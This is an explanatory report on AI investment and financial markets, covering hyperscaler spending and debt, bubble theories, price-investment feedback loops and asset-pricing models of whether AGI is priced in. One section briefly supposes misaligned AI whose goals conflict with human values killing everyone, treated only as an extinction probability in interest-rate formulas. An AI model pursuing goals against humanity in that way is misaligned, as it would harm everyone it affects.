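# AI investment and financial markets: booms, busts and whether AGI is priced in

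## How share prices, interest rates and AI spending are connected

Companies that build advanced AI spend heavily for years before most of the income arrives. They cover the gap by using profits from older businesses, selling shares and borrowing. The terms on which they can raise money depend on what investors believe about AI. A company with a high share price can raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake, and lenders who are confident of its future profits charge it lower interest. The sums are now so large that if investors changed their minds about AI, stock markets, borrowing costs and AI development could all be disrupted together.

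Economists also work backwards from prices to infer what investors believe. They ask whether markets already allow for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Most of the economics papers instead use the term "transformative AI", meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, growth or human survival.

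### Who pays whom

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. They get much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the large cloud companies (such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) that build most AI data centres. The hyperscalers buy chips, above all from Nvidia. Shareholders and lenders finance these companies. The lenders include banks, bond investors and private credit funds (investment funds that make loans). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that a hyperscaler often signs a contract to use a data centre that someone else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments.

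The roles overlap a good deal. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Chipmakers also often finance their customers' purchases, a practice known as circular financing. Bad news about one of these companies therefore tends to hurt several of them.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply) of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Adding the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that all five companies except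 Microsoft spent more on such assets in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Borrowing covers part of the shortfall. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What a share is worth

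A share entitles its owner to a slice of whatever the company pays out in future. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because today's money could earn interest in the meantime, and because the later payment might never come. Investors therefore mark down each future payment by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. The marked-down figure is the payment's present value. If D₁ is the payment investors expect in one year, D₂ the payment in two years and so on, and r is the discount rate, the share is worth

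D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If a company will pay $100 in twenty years, that payment is worth $37.69 today at a discount rate of 5% and $25.84 at 7%. The higher rate lowers its value by 31%, though nothing about the company has changed. The same rise in the rate cuts the value of a payment due in one year by less than 2%. Much of what investors hope to earn from AI lies far in the future, so AI share prices are unusually sensitive to the discount rate.

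Distant payments affect today's share price even though most shareholders plan to sell long before the twentieth year. The price the next buyer will pay also depends on later payments, and so does the price after that. *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014) shows that resale prices drop out of the sum if the price investors expect in the far future shrinks toward zero when discounted. This condition matters for the definition of a bubble.

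### Interest rates and yields

The discount rate is the return an investor could get without risk, usually from government bonds, plus the extra return investors want for holding something as uncertain as a share. This extra return is called the equity risk premium.

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it pays out. A bond that promises $100 in one year and sells for $95.24 yields 5%. If its price falls to $93.46, it yields 7%. Bond prices and yields always move in opposite directions, by the same arithmetic as for the share above. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, which is the gain in what the money will buy. With a yield of 5% and expected inflation of 3%, the real rate is about 2%. The US government also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real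 rates directly.

When safe yields rise, investors demand a higher return from shares, so share prices fall unless investors also raise their profit forecasts. In November 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds was near 5% (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*), and the Federal Reserve was still raising its own rate. AI may be part of the reason yields are high. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to invest in AI compete with other borrowers for savings, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) tentatively suggests that this demand may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. However, it attributes most of the rise in British yields to higher expected central bank rates, which it traces to energy prices and resilient growth. If AI borrowing is pushing up real interest rates, it is also raising the rate at which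 investors discount future profits from AI.

Faster dividend growth has the opposite effect and raises share prices. If dividends grow at a steady rate g for ever, the sum above simplifies to next year's dividend divided by r − g. With a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%, a share is worth 25 times next year's dividend. If growth rises to 4%, the multiple rises to about 33. If the discount rate also rises, to 8%, the multiple returns to 25. A technology that raises growth and interest rates by the same amount could therefore leave this ratio unchanged, so a flat ratio is weak evidence that investors expect nothing unusual.

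The risk premium also makes share prices harder to interpret. 樊 reports that the premium is near the low end of its historical range on the Federal Reserve's measure. A fall in the premium from five percentage points to three raises share prices as much as a two-point fall in real interest rates. Part of the high level of share prices in 2026 may therefore reflect investors' willingness to bear risk rather than optimism about AI.

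### Efficient markets and what "priced in" means

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices always "fully reflect" the available information, as Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist most closely associated with it, put it in 1970. Competition between traders makes this happen. If traders learn that a company will earn more than others think, they buy its shares, which pushes up the price until the shares are no longer a bargain. After that, the price moves only on fresh news, which nobody can forecast.

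The evidence for this is good over short periods. *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) recounts Fama's finding that the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged only 0.03 among thirty large American companies between 1957 and 1962. Event studies, which track average share prices in the days around a type of announcement, mostly find an immediate jump and no drift afterwards. Earnings announcements are the best-known exception, and Campbell notes that even this drift has weakened.

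Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, accepts these findings but denies that they settle much. If a fashion for some kind of share pushed its price far too high and then faded over ten years, the day-to-day changes would look almost as random as in an efficient market. Shiller therefore compared American share prices since 1871 with the dividends that companies went on to pay, discounted at a constant rate. A good forecast should vary less than what it forecasts, because it leaves out surprises, but share prices varied far more than the discounted dividends. Critics objected to the statistics, with some justification, and Campbell and Shiller reworked the test to meet their objections. The new test still rejected the simple model in which share prices are good forecasts of discounted dividends. An AI company's share price can therefore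 respond within minutes to the release of a new AI model and still be a very bad forecast of the next twenty years.

Investors say an event is "priced in" when market prices already reflect it, so that its arrival would not by itself move them. In practice, an event can be partly priced in. Suppose a share will be worth $150 if a company's AI product succeeds and $50 if it fails, and investors think the chances are even. If we ignore the extra return investors want for taking risk and for waiting, the share trades at $100. If the product then succeeds, the price rises by half, even though investors had correctly priced in an even chance of success. Similarly, if investors correctly put the chance of AGI at one in ten, prices would still move sharply if it arrived.

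### Why no test of a price stands alone

Every test of whether a market is efficient relies on a model of what the correct price would be, so it tests the model too. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem.

Institutional Investor's *The great divide over market efficiency* uses the standard example of the capital asset pricing model, which holds that a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers have found shares whose returns do not fit the model. Investors may misprice these shares, or they may price them correctly and care about risks that the model leaves out. Shiller's result is open to the same doubt, because his test assumed a constant discount rate. If investors have good reasons to change the rate they apply,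 prices can swing more than dividends without anyone being irrational.

If we assume that the market is efficient and add a model, we can use prices to make forecasts. Fama did this with inflation in 1975. If the real interest rate is constant, any change in ordinary interest rates must come from a change in the inflation that investors expect, so we can infer their forecast from the rate. American data from 1953 to 1971 fitted this idea well. Shortly afterwards, real interest rates began to vary and the method stopped working.

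Low bond yields show whether investors expect AGI soon only when combined with other evidence. Suppose real yields are low and, according to some model, they would be high if investors expected AGI soon. Investors may not expect it, they may be slow to take in the evidence, or the model may be wrong about how AGI would affect yields.

### What counts as a bubble

Here, a bubble means a price higher than expected future payments can justify when discounted at the right rate. Identifying one therefore requires a judgment about the right discount rate, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again and one reason economists disagree about the word. Shiller, who thinks no definition is widely accepted, describes a bubble as a social epidemic in which news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm, and the enthusiasm spreads stories that seem to justify the prices. A bubble can also form among calm buyers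 if they expect to resell at ever higher prices. Campbell's condition on far-future prices rules out this second case.

Fama is sceptical of the idea of bubbles and defines one more strictly, as an irrational rise "that implies a predictable strong decline". In an interview that Econlib quotes, Fama said that people call prices too high all the time, and we remember the ones who turned out to be right.

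Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested that standard in *Bubbles for Fama*. They studied the 40 occasions since 1928 on which shares in an American industry had at least doubled within two years and had also beaten the rest of the market by 100 percentage points. Over the next two years these industries earned about the same as the market on average, which supports Fama. But in 21 of the 40 cases prices fell by 40% or more at some point within those two years. The chance of such a crash was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150. Average returns still matched the market's because some industries kept rising, and even the ones that crashed first gained another 30% on average. An investor who correctly predicted a crash would have lost money betting on it for about six months. Forty cases is a small sample, and several belong to the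 same boom, but sector data from other countries gave a similar result.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Will AI transform the economy? Will the companies that now build it earn the profits? Are their shares fairly priced? These questions can have different answers, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

The usual example is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay networks for the internet. They were right about the technology, which transformed the economy, and demand eventually caught up with what they had built. By then many of them had gone bankrupt, Croucher recalls, though their networks kept working. Many of the companies therefore never saw the profits, and people who had bought their shares near the top had paid far too much.

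A company's success also doesn't guarantee good returns for its shareholders. If its share price made sense only if profits grew tenfold over ten years, and they grow fivefold, shareholders will probably do badly. Conversely, shares in a company that sells useful but unremarkable software may be fairly priced, or cheap, even if AI never transforms anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) accepts that AI may bring large productivity gains but warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Hyperscalers' earnings have so far roughly kept up with those expectations, but that record covers only a few years, and the prices depend on profits much further in the future.

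A bond pays no more if AI transforms the economy, but its owner can lose most of the money if the borrower builds too much too early. As debt replaces profits as a source of funds for AI, more of the money comes from investors in this position.

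## Economic theory of the loop between share prices and AI investment

When AI shares rise, companies can invest more, and the extra investment can push the shares up further. The loop also runs in reverse. Its strength depends on how much investment responds to share prices and how much share prices respond to investment. Economists disagree about both, and about whether such a loop can occur only if investors make mistakes.

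### How a higher share price leads to more investment

Tobin's q, named after the American economist James Tobin, is the standard measure of the incentive to build. It is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. If investors value a data-centre company at $15 billion and its data centres would cost $10 billion to build, q is 1.5. Each further dollar of construction creates about $1.50 of market value, so shareholders gain if the company builds. If q is 0.8, it is cheaper to buy an existing company than to build a new one.

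Companies don't build everything at once when q is high, because hurried construction costs more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, uses a common rule for this:

yearly growth of the capital stock = ψ ln q − δ

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q. If δ is 5% and ψ is 0.5, the capital stock stays constant when q is about 1.11, grows by 4% a year when q is 1.2, and grows by 15% a year when q is 1.5.

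The discount rate also affects investment, because it is the company's cost of capital, the return that a new project has to beat. A data centre expected to earn 8% a year is worth building at a discount rate of 7% but not at 9%.

Companies also spend their shares directly. A lab that promises an engineer $1 million in shares gives up 10,000 of them at $100 each, but 20,000 at $50. While the price is high, it can hire with shares and keep its cash for chips.

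Acquisitions work in a similar way. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, has a billion shares and trades at 40 times earnings, or $40 a share. It issues 125 million new shares to buy a $5 billion company that earns $500 million. Earnings per share rise from $1.00 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. If investors keep paying 40 times earnings, the share price rises to about $53, which makes the next purchase easier.

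A low price has the opposite effect and can make a company a takeover target. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, examines companies whose shares fell because mutual funds had to sell them to repay departing investors. These sales had little to do with the companies' prospects, so they help to separate the effect of the price from the effect of bad news. A fall from the upper to the lower quartile of valuations raised the likelihood of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with a usual likelihood of 6%. The result concerns takeovers rather than construction, but it is good evidence that a share price can change what happens to a company.

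Debt adds another link to the loop, because lenders often limit a loan to a fraction of the value of the assets that secure it. Suppose a company owns data centres worth $100 million, owes $60 million and may borrow up to 60% of their value. If their value rises by 10%, it can borrow another $15 million to buy or build more. If their value falls by 10%, it is over the limit, and unless it has spare cash it must sell $15 million of assets to get back under it. Other companies in the same position will be selling too, which lowers the value of everyone's collateral. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist named this mechanism the financial accelerator in the 1990s. It could be severe in AI because few buyers outside the industry want AI chips.

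### The fear that the next funding round will fail

Young companies usually raise money in stages, and each stage depends on the one after it. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study what happens when investors fear that later funding won't be available, a risk they call financing risk.

Suppose a venture needs $10 million to find out whether its technology works, and the chance that it does is 20%. If it works, another $40 million will turn the venture into a company worth $200 million. An investor who can stop after the first stage spends $18 million on average for an expected $40 million, a gain of $22 million. Now suppose that a venture whose technology works has only a 50% chance of raising the $40 million. The expected gain drops to $6 million. If that chance falls below about 31%, the first stage is not worth funding.

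The founders could protect themselves from financing risk by raising all $50 million at the start. But if they would then spend it whether or not the technology works, investors would be paying $50 million for an expected payoff of $40 million. A safer venture could still raise everything up front. With a 90% chance of success and a final value of $60 million, it would give investors an expected gain of $4 million. Financing risk therefore does the most harm to the most novel ventures, because their investors gain the most from being able to stop funding them.

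Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" markets to get through their early years. In an earlier draft, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (2011), they went further and suggested that financial markets drive bubbles of innovation rather than merely respond to inventions. An AI lab that pays for each generation of models by raising a larger round risks investors refusing the next one, even if its research goes well. This fear can be self-fulfilling, because an investor who expects others to refuse the next round has good reason to refuse the current one.

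### How investment raises share prices

AI spending raises the chipmaker's profits before its full cost reaches the buyer's, because the chipmaker records revenue as soon as it delivers the chips, whereas the buyer spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to produce. The chipmaker reports a profit of $6 billion. The cloud company, which expects the chips to last five years, records a cost of $2 billion in the first year. Their combined profits rise by $4 billion that year, even if the cloud company has not yet earned any revenue from the chips. The cloud company records another $2 billion of cost in each of the next four years, and the chipmaker earns nothing more unless it sells more chips.

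High profits during a building boom are therefore partly a result of the boom. They can support share prices for some time, but they aren't evidence that revenue from AI services will cover the cost of the hardware.

The slower route runs through the technology. Spending buys computing power, which helps labs to train better models and serve more users, and customers pay for the results. Any of these steps can fail, but the last may be the most likely to. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the pay-off depends less on what AI can do than on how fast organisations adopt it, which happens "at human speed".

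### A numerical example

Suppose investors become more optimistic and the market value of AI companies rises by one dollar. Let a be the extra yearly investment that follows from each dollar of market value, and b the market value that each dollar of yearly investment adds. The first dollar leads to a dollars of investment, which adds ab dollars of market value. That leads to more investment, which adds (ab)² dollars, and so on. The total increase in market value is

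1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab)

provided that ab is less than 1.

For example, suppose that suppliers keep 50 cents of every dollar of AI spending as profit, and that investors pay 20 times yearly profits for their shares. Each dollar of yearly spending then adds $10 of market value, so b is 10. If each dollar of market value raises yearly investment by five cents, ab is 0.5 and the total effect is twice the initial one. Optimism that initially raises market value by $1 trillion ends up raising it by $2 trillion, and yearly investment by $100 billion. About 97% of the rise is complete after four further rounds.

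If ab is 0.9, the same trillion dollars becomes ten trillion, and if ab is 0.95, it becomes twenty trillion. When ab is close to 1, small changes in either link have enormous effects on the total, so forecasts of it are nearly worthless. When ab is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and something outside the formula has to stop the process.

The value of b is 10 only if investors expect the spending to recur every year. If they treat it as a single purchase, a dollar of spending adds 50 cents to suppliers' value, so ab is 0.025 and the loop has little effect. Investors can therefore create a strong loop by mistaking a temporary building programme for a permanent one.

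In practice a and b fall as a boom goes on. Chips, electricity and skilled builders run short, so a dollar of market value leads to less construction. Interest rates may rise as companies compete for savings. Each additional data centre serves less valuable uses than the one before, and investors learn from sales figures whether their hopes were reasonable. The formula is also too simple because it treats rises and falls alike. A company can cancel an order in a week, but it cannot get back what it has spent on a half-finished building, and lenders force sales only when prices fall.

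### Reflexivity and learning from prices

The investor George Soros calls this kind of loop reflexivity. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he argues that investors' opinions of a company affect the company itself, so there is no independent "true value" for the price to settle on. In his account, a boom usually starts from a real trend and a misconception about it. Rising prices strengthen the trend, which seems to confirm the misconception, until the gap between hopes and results grows too wide and the process reverses. One of his main cases was companies using their highly priced shares to buy other companies, as in the example above. The theory is useful for describing booms but poor for forecasting, because it gives no way to calculate when the gap is too wide.

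Academic work on feedback makes the narrower claim that share prices can change a company's future by conveying information, even if nobody is mistaken. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) review the idea that managers learn from share prices, which goes back to Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. A chipmaker's managers know their own factories well, but traders may know more about whether hospitals and law firms will pay for AI. If the shares drop when the company announces a new factory, the managers may reconsider. Lenders, employees and customers can also draw conclusions from the price.

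This kind of learning can still make prices misleading. Suppose a trader discovers that a planned data centre will lose money, and bets against the company's shares. The price falls, the managers notice and cancel the project, and the company avoids the loss, which spoils the trader's bet. A trader who buys on good news benefits instead, because the purchase encourages managers to expand a profitable project. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang show in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that traders may therefore choose not to trade on bad news, so it enters prices more slowly than good news. If this happens in AI, share prices will be too high when managers most need a warning that a project will lose money.

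How much managers learn from share prices is less certain. *Strategic Information Revelation and Capital Allocation*, a study of American listed companies between 1990 and 2010, tested the prediction that managers who know less would pay more attention to the share price. It found that their investment was no more sensitive to the price than that of well-informed managers. The study concludes that companies do learn from prices, but that the effect on investment is limited.

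### Speculative growth

An investment boom creates heavy demand for funding, which should push up interest rates and stifle the boom. Caballero, Farhi and Hammour argue in *Speculative Growth* (2006) that sensible investors can still expect cheap funding to last, because growth can create its own funding. As incomes rise, people save more. Tax revenues rise, so the government borrows less. Foreign savers send money to a country with better prospects than their own, new equipment gets cheaper, and growing companies find it easier to borrow.

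If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. When investors expect plentiful funding, they pay high prices for shares, companies invest, and the resulting growth supplies the funding. When they expect scarce funding, they pay low prices and the growth never comes. High valuations are therefore partly self-fulfilling, but only in an economy where the high level of capital is possible.

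The cost of expanding quickly has to fall within a middle range. If expansion is too expensive, the economy can't afford to move to the higher level. If it is very cheap, new capital appears so fast that existing capital never becomes scarce, and investors don't get the capital gains that make the boom attractive. Caballero and colleagues had in mind the United States in the 1990s, when real yields on ten-year government bonds averaged about two percentage points less than in the 1980s. They calculate that this decline could explain more than half of the rise in American share prices in the second half of the decade. In an earlier version, Caballero and colleagues (2004) note that such a boom can make people better off and still crash.

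Caballero has since applied the idea to AI. In this model, a data centre works like extra labour. Normally the return on machines falls as companies add more of them per worker. But if AI adds workers as well as machines, the amount of ordinary equipment per worker, human or artificial, stays constant, and so does the return. Meanwhile, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they grow richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which supports a larger stock of capital. The economy can have low or high capital, but capital must pass a threshold between the two before the high-capital economy can sustain itself.

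In the January 2026 version of Caballero's paper, rational investors could move the economy to the high-capital state if they all expected it to get there, and a loss of confidence could send it back. Caballero called this "a possibility argument". In the July revision, rational investors never move the economy out of the low-capital state. It reaches the high-capital state only if investors temporarily overestimate the return on AI capital and bid its price too high.

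Investors' optimism then has to last until the capital stock passes the threshold. In the revised model, they start by expecting an excess return of x₀, which results fail to confirm. After t years the expected excess return has shrunk to x₀/(1 + ht), where h measures how quickly investors learn. It halves in ten years if h is 0.1 and in two years if h is 0.5. If the capital stock passes the threshold before the optimism fades, share prices fall but the economy continues to the high-capital state. Otherwise, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it began. In both cases q ends at its original level, so a fall in share prices would not by itself show that the boom had failed.

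Caballero did not fit his theoretical model to data. The model requires that the wages a unit of AI capital saves each year exceed the cost of its wear and tear. This looks demanding for AI, because chips go out of date much faster than railways or office buildings. The reassuring result that workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even after a crash, depends heavily on the assumptions that workers own no shares and can't become unemployed.

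### A boom and a fall with rational investors

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) offers a different account, which starts from uncertainty about how productive a new technology will be. In their model, shares rise and fall as in a bubble, although investors make no systematic mistakes and prices do not drive investment.

Uncertainty of this kind can raise a share price. Suppose a company's profits have an even chance of staying flat or growing 20% a year for ten years. Average profits after ten years are 3.6 times today's. If profits grew by a certain 10% a year, they would be only 2.6 times today's, because compounding adds more to profits in the good case than it takes away in the bad case. While the technology is small, investors can hold shares in it alongside many other investments, so they demand little extra return for the risk and pay a high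 price.

As good results come in, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt almost every company at once, so investors can't diversify the risk away. They demand a higher return, which lowers share prices. Prices still rise at first because the good news about profits outweighs this effect, but they fall once the risk becomes the larger influence. Investors don't expect the fall because they don't know whether the economy will adopt the technology. Adoption happened in about 2% of 50,000 simulated histories, and only those histories would be remembered as revolutions.

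The account predicts that beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, will rise sharply as adoption approaches. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall by 20% when the market falls by 10%. Pástor and Veronesi found that the beta of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, measured against other American shares, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002. They found a similar rise for American railway shares in the 1850s.

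Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that prices rise and then fall only if the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, risk rises smoothly and share prices climb throughout, at least with the standard settings. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that market value fell relative to the accounting value of companies' assets even when the date was flexible, but this happened because the accounting value grew faster than share prices.

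Gutierrez and Ready also looked at profits. If rising risk caused the dot-com crash, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still going up. Instead, NASDAQ companies' profitability fell steeply along with their share prices. Pástor and Veronesi's evidence on beta still needs an explanation, but rising risk alone probably didn't cause the crash. Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' prices and profits were rising together as of March 2026.

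### Reasons to think the loop is weak

Companies with large profits have done much of the AI build-out. A company that pays for a data centre out of cash doesn't need to sell shares or pledge collateral, so a fall in its share price doesn't reduce its budget. This argument was stronger a few years ago, before capital expenditure at most of the largest builders exceeded the cash from their operations.

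Share prices and investment may also rise together because both respond to the same news. If a new model proves unexpectedly useful, investors buy AI shares and companies order chips, even if neither group pays attention to the other. Jamison (2025), in *Is AI a Circular Money Machine?*, takes roughly this view, arguing that the boom rests on a real technological change and that the web of deals between AI companies is little cause for alarm. If the same news drives both share prices and capital expenditure, a simple correlation between them would greatly overstate a.

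Rivalry gives companies another reason to invest regardless of their share prices. If a few winners will take most of the market, a company that cuts back may lose its place for good. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, models AI investment as a contest of this kind. Such contests waste money. In a simple version, two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each does best to spend $25 billion if the other does too. If both spent $1 billion instead, their chances would be the same and they would save $48 billion between them, but either could then gain by spending more.

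In the working paper's model, which uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals, AI investment is about 1.5 times the socially optimal level, and about three times that level where demand responds less to price. A weak link from share prices to investment is therefore not very reassuring, because companies can build far too much without any encouragement from the stock market. In this model, larger booms lead to deeper busts. Debt restores the loop between share prices and investment, since companies that borrow to keep up with competitors must sell specialised hardware at low prices if revenue disappoints.

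### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Share prices can rise and then fall under all of the theories, so a crash alone would not show which is right. The theories differ more about interest rates, profits and what happens to investment after prices fall.

| Account | Real interest rates in the boom | Expected profits when prices fall | Investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | Long-term rates stay low | Fall as confidence and funding go | Collapses |
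| Caballero, July 2026 | Rise, then end lower if the boom succeeds | Fall as investors correct their optimism | Continues if capital has passed the threshold |
| Pástor and Veronesi | No prediction | Still rising | The wider economy adopts the technology |
| *The AI investment race* | No prediction | Fall as revenue disappoints | Falls further after a larger boom |

High real interest rates in 2026 fit Caballero's revised model better than the 2006 theory, but this is weak support because energy prices and government borrowing can also raise rates. Records of what investors expected would be better evidence. If investors had forecast much higher returns than AI capital went on to earn, that would suggest overoptimism, though a single disappointment could also be bad luck.

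To measure the loop, researchers need share prices to move for reasons unrelated to AI. Forced sales by mutual funds, which Edmans and colleagues used to study takeovers, are one possible source of such movements. If AI companies cut their building plans after forced sales push down their share prices, the effect of share prices on investment (*a*) is large. If only the companies that depend on new shares and loans cut back, the loop works mainly through financing. If cash-rich companies also cut back, their managers are probably learning from the price or trying to please shareholders.

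## What theory says prices would look like if investors expected AGI

The best-known model of how beliefs about AGI would change prices comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They consider two extreme outcomes, one in which AI raises world economic growth to more than 30% a year and one in which AI with goals that conflict with human values kills everyone. They argue that investors who expected either outcome would push up real interest rates, while share prices could rise or fall. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that AI's effect on interest rates has since been debated at the Federal Reserve.

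### Why fast growth and extinction would both raise interest rates

People save so they can spend later. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra $100 then is worth less to them than $100 now, because they will already own most of what they want, so they save less or borrow. People who expect everyone to be dead in ten years have no reason to save for that date. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises.

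The standard formula, with extinction risk written separately, is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The remaining term, γ, measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

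With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise the rate to 11%, and growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point.

Companies' borrowing to build data centres also pushes interest rates up, as Halperin notes in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It would do so even if households never thought about AGI.

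The argument applies to long-term rates. Central banks largely control short-term rates, and raising them slows the economy for a while, so high short-term rates often come before weak growth.

### Why uncertainty can lower interest rates

The formula assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, because an extra dollar is worth most to them if they turn out to be poor. Under a common assumption about how growth varies, this extra saving lowers the interest rate by ½γ²V, where V is the variance of growth.

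Suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4%, but people who were previously certain about growth now face a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If γ is 1, faster growth adds two points to the interest rate and precautionary saving subtracts half a point. If γ is 4, faster growth adds eight points and precautionary saving subtracts eight, so the rate doesn't change, and any further uncertainty would lower it.

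The effect on interest rates therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make people poorer. Chow and colleagues show that news which raises consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none always increases the interest rate. If people might also lose their livelihoods to AI, the rate could fall. The prospect of extinction raises the rate, but the prospect of a disaster that people survive can lower it, because survivors would badly need their savings.

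### How much a chance of AGI would move a long-term yield

Investors are more likely to think AGI might arrive than to be sure it will. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 10% in year 10 and stays there. What happens to the yield on a 30-year bond?

With γ at 1, we can value a dollar in year 30 by dividing it by the growth in consumption until then. Without AGI, consumption grows about 1.8-fold, so the dollar is worth 55.2 cents. With AGI, consumption grows about 8.2-fold and the dollar is worth 12.2 cents. The probability-weighted average is 46.6 cents, which corresponds to a discount of about 2.6% a year. Adding 1% for impatience gives a yield of about 3.6%, compared with 3% if there were no chance of AGI.

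This is a small rise for a one-in-five chance of the largest economic change in centuries, but the yield could not rise much further at those odds. Even if AGI made everyone so rich that a dollar in year 30 was worth nothing to them, the 80% chance of ordinary growth would still support the bond's price, and the yield would stay just under 3.8%. A 20% chance of extinction before year 30 would have the same effect, because a dollar is also worthless if nobody is alive to spend it.

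If AGI raised growth to only 4%, the 30-year yield would be about 3.2%. The ten-year yield wouldn't change in any of these growth examples, since a ten-year bond pays out before the growth begins.

Before writing their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published a similar calculation in an online post. They assumed that the yearly probability of transformative AI starts at 2% and rises to 4%, for a total of a little over 60% within thirty years. They also assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. This gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

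Timing had a much larger effect. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, with the same yearly probability afterwards, raised the 30-year rate by 13.0 percentage points. A 50% chance within ten years raised it by 6.5 points. These chances work out to about 13% and 7% a year, so each percentage point of yearly probability adds roughly one point to the long-term rate when AI would make later dollars nearly worthless.

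With a 20% chance by 2043, the rate rose by 1.1 points, more than in the example above because the probability kept rising after that date. With a 10% chance by 2043, it rose by half a point. Changes in inflation risk or government borrowing can easily hide a move of that size. The interest-rate test can therefore rule out a widespread belief that explosive growth or extinction is likely within a few years, but it is of little use for detecting a belief that either is a distant possibility.

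The test is also of little use for milder kinds of AGI. AI that could do most intellectual work might still be slow to change hospitals, factories and building sites. Halperin accepts that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates, even though it would be extremely fast for a rich country.

### Why share prices are a less clear signal

In the simple formula from earlier in the report, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, and we ignore extinction and the extra return for risk, then

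r − g = ρ + (γ − 1)g

Whether faster growth outweighs the higher discount rate it brings therefore depends on γ. Suppose ρ is 3% and growth rises from 2% to 4%. If γ is 0.5, the ratio of price to next year's dividend doubles from 50 to 100. If γ is 1, it stays at 33. If γ is 2, it falls from 20 to 14. So investors could expect faster growth and still pay less for the average share.

Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1. Chow and colleagues note that papers on the whole economy often use values above 1, while papers on asset prices typically use values below 1. They cite an estimate from the behaviour of mortgage borrowers that implies a value of 10, though their own comparisons of growth forecasts with interest rates suggest about 0.5. Faster growth raises interest rates for any positive γ, so this disagreement affects only how far they would rise, whereas for share prices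 even the direction is uncertain.

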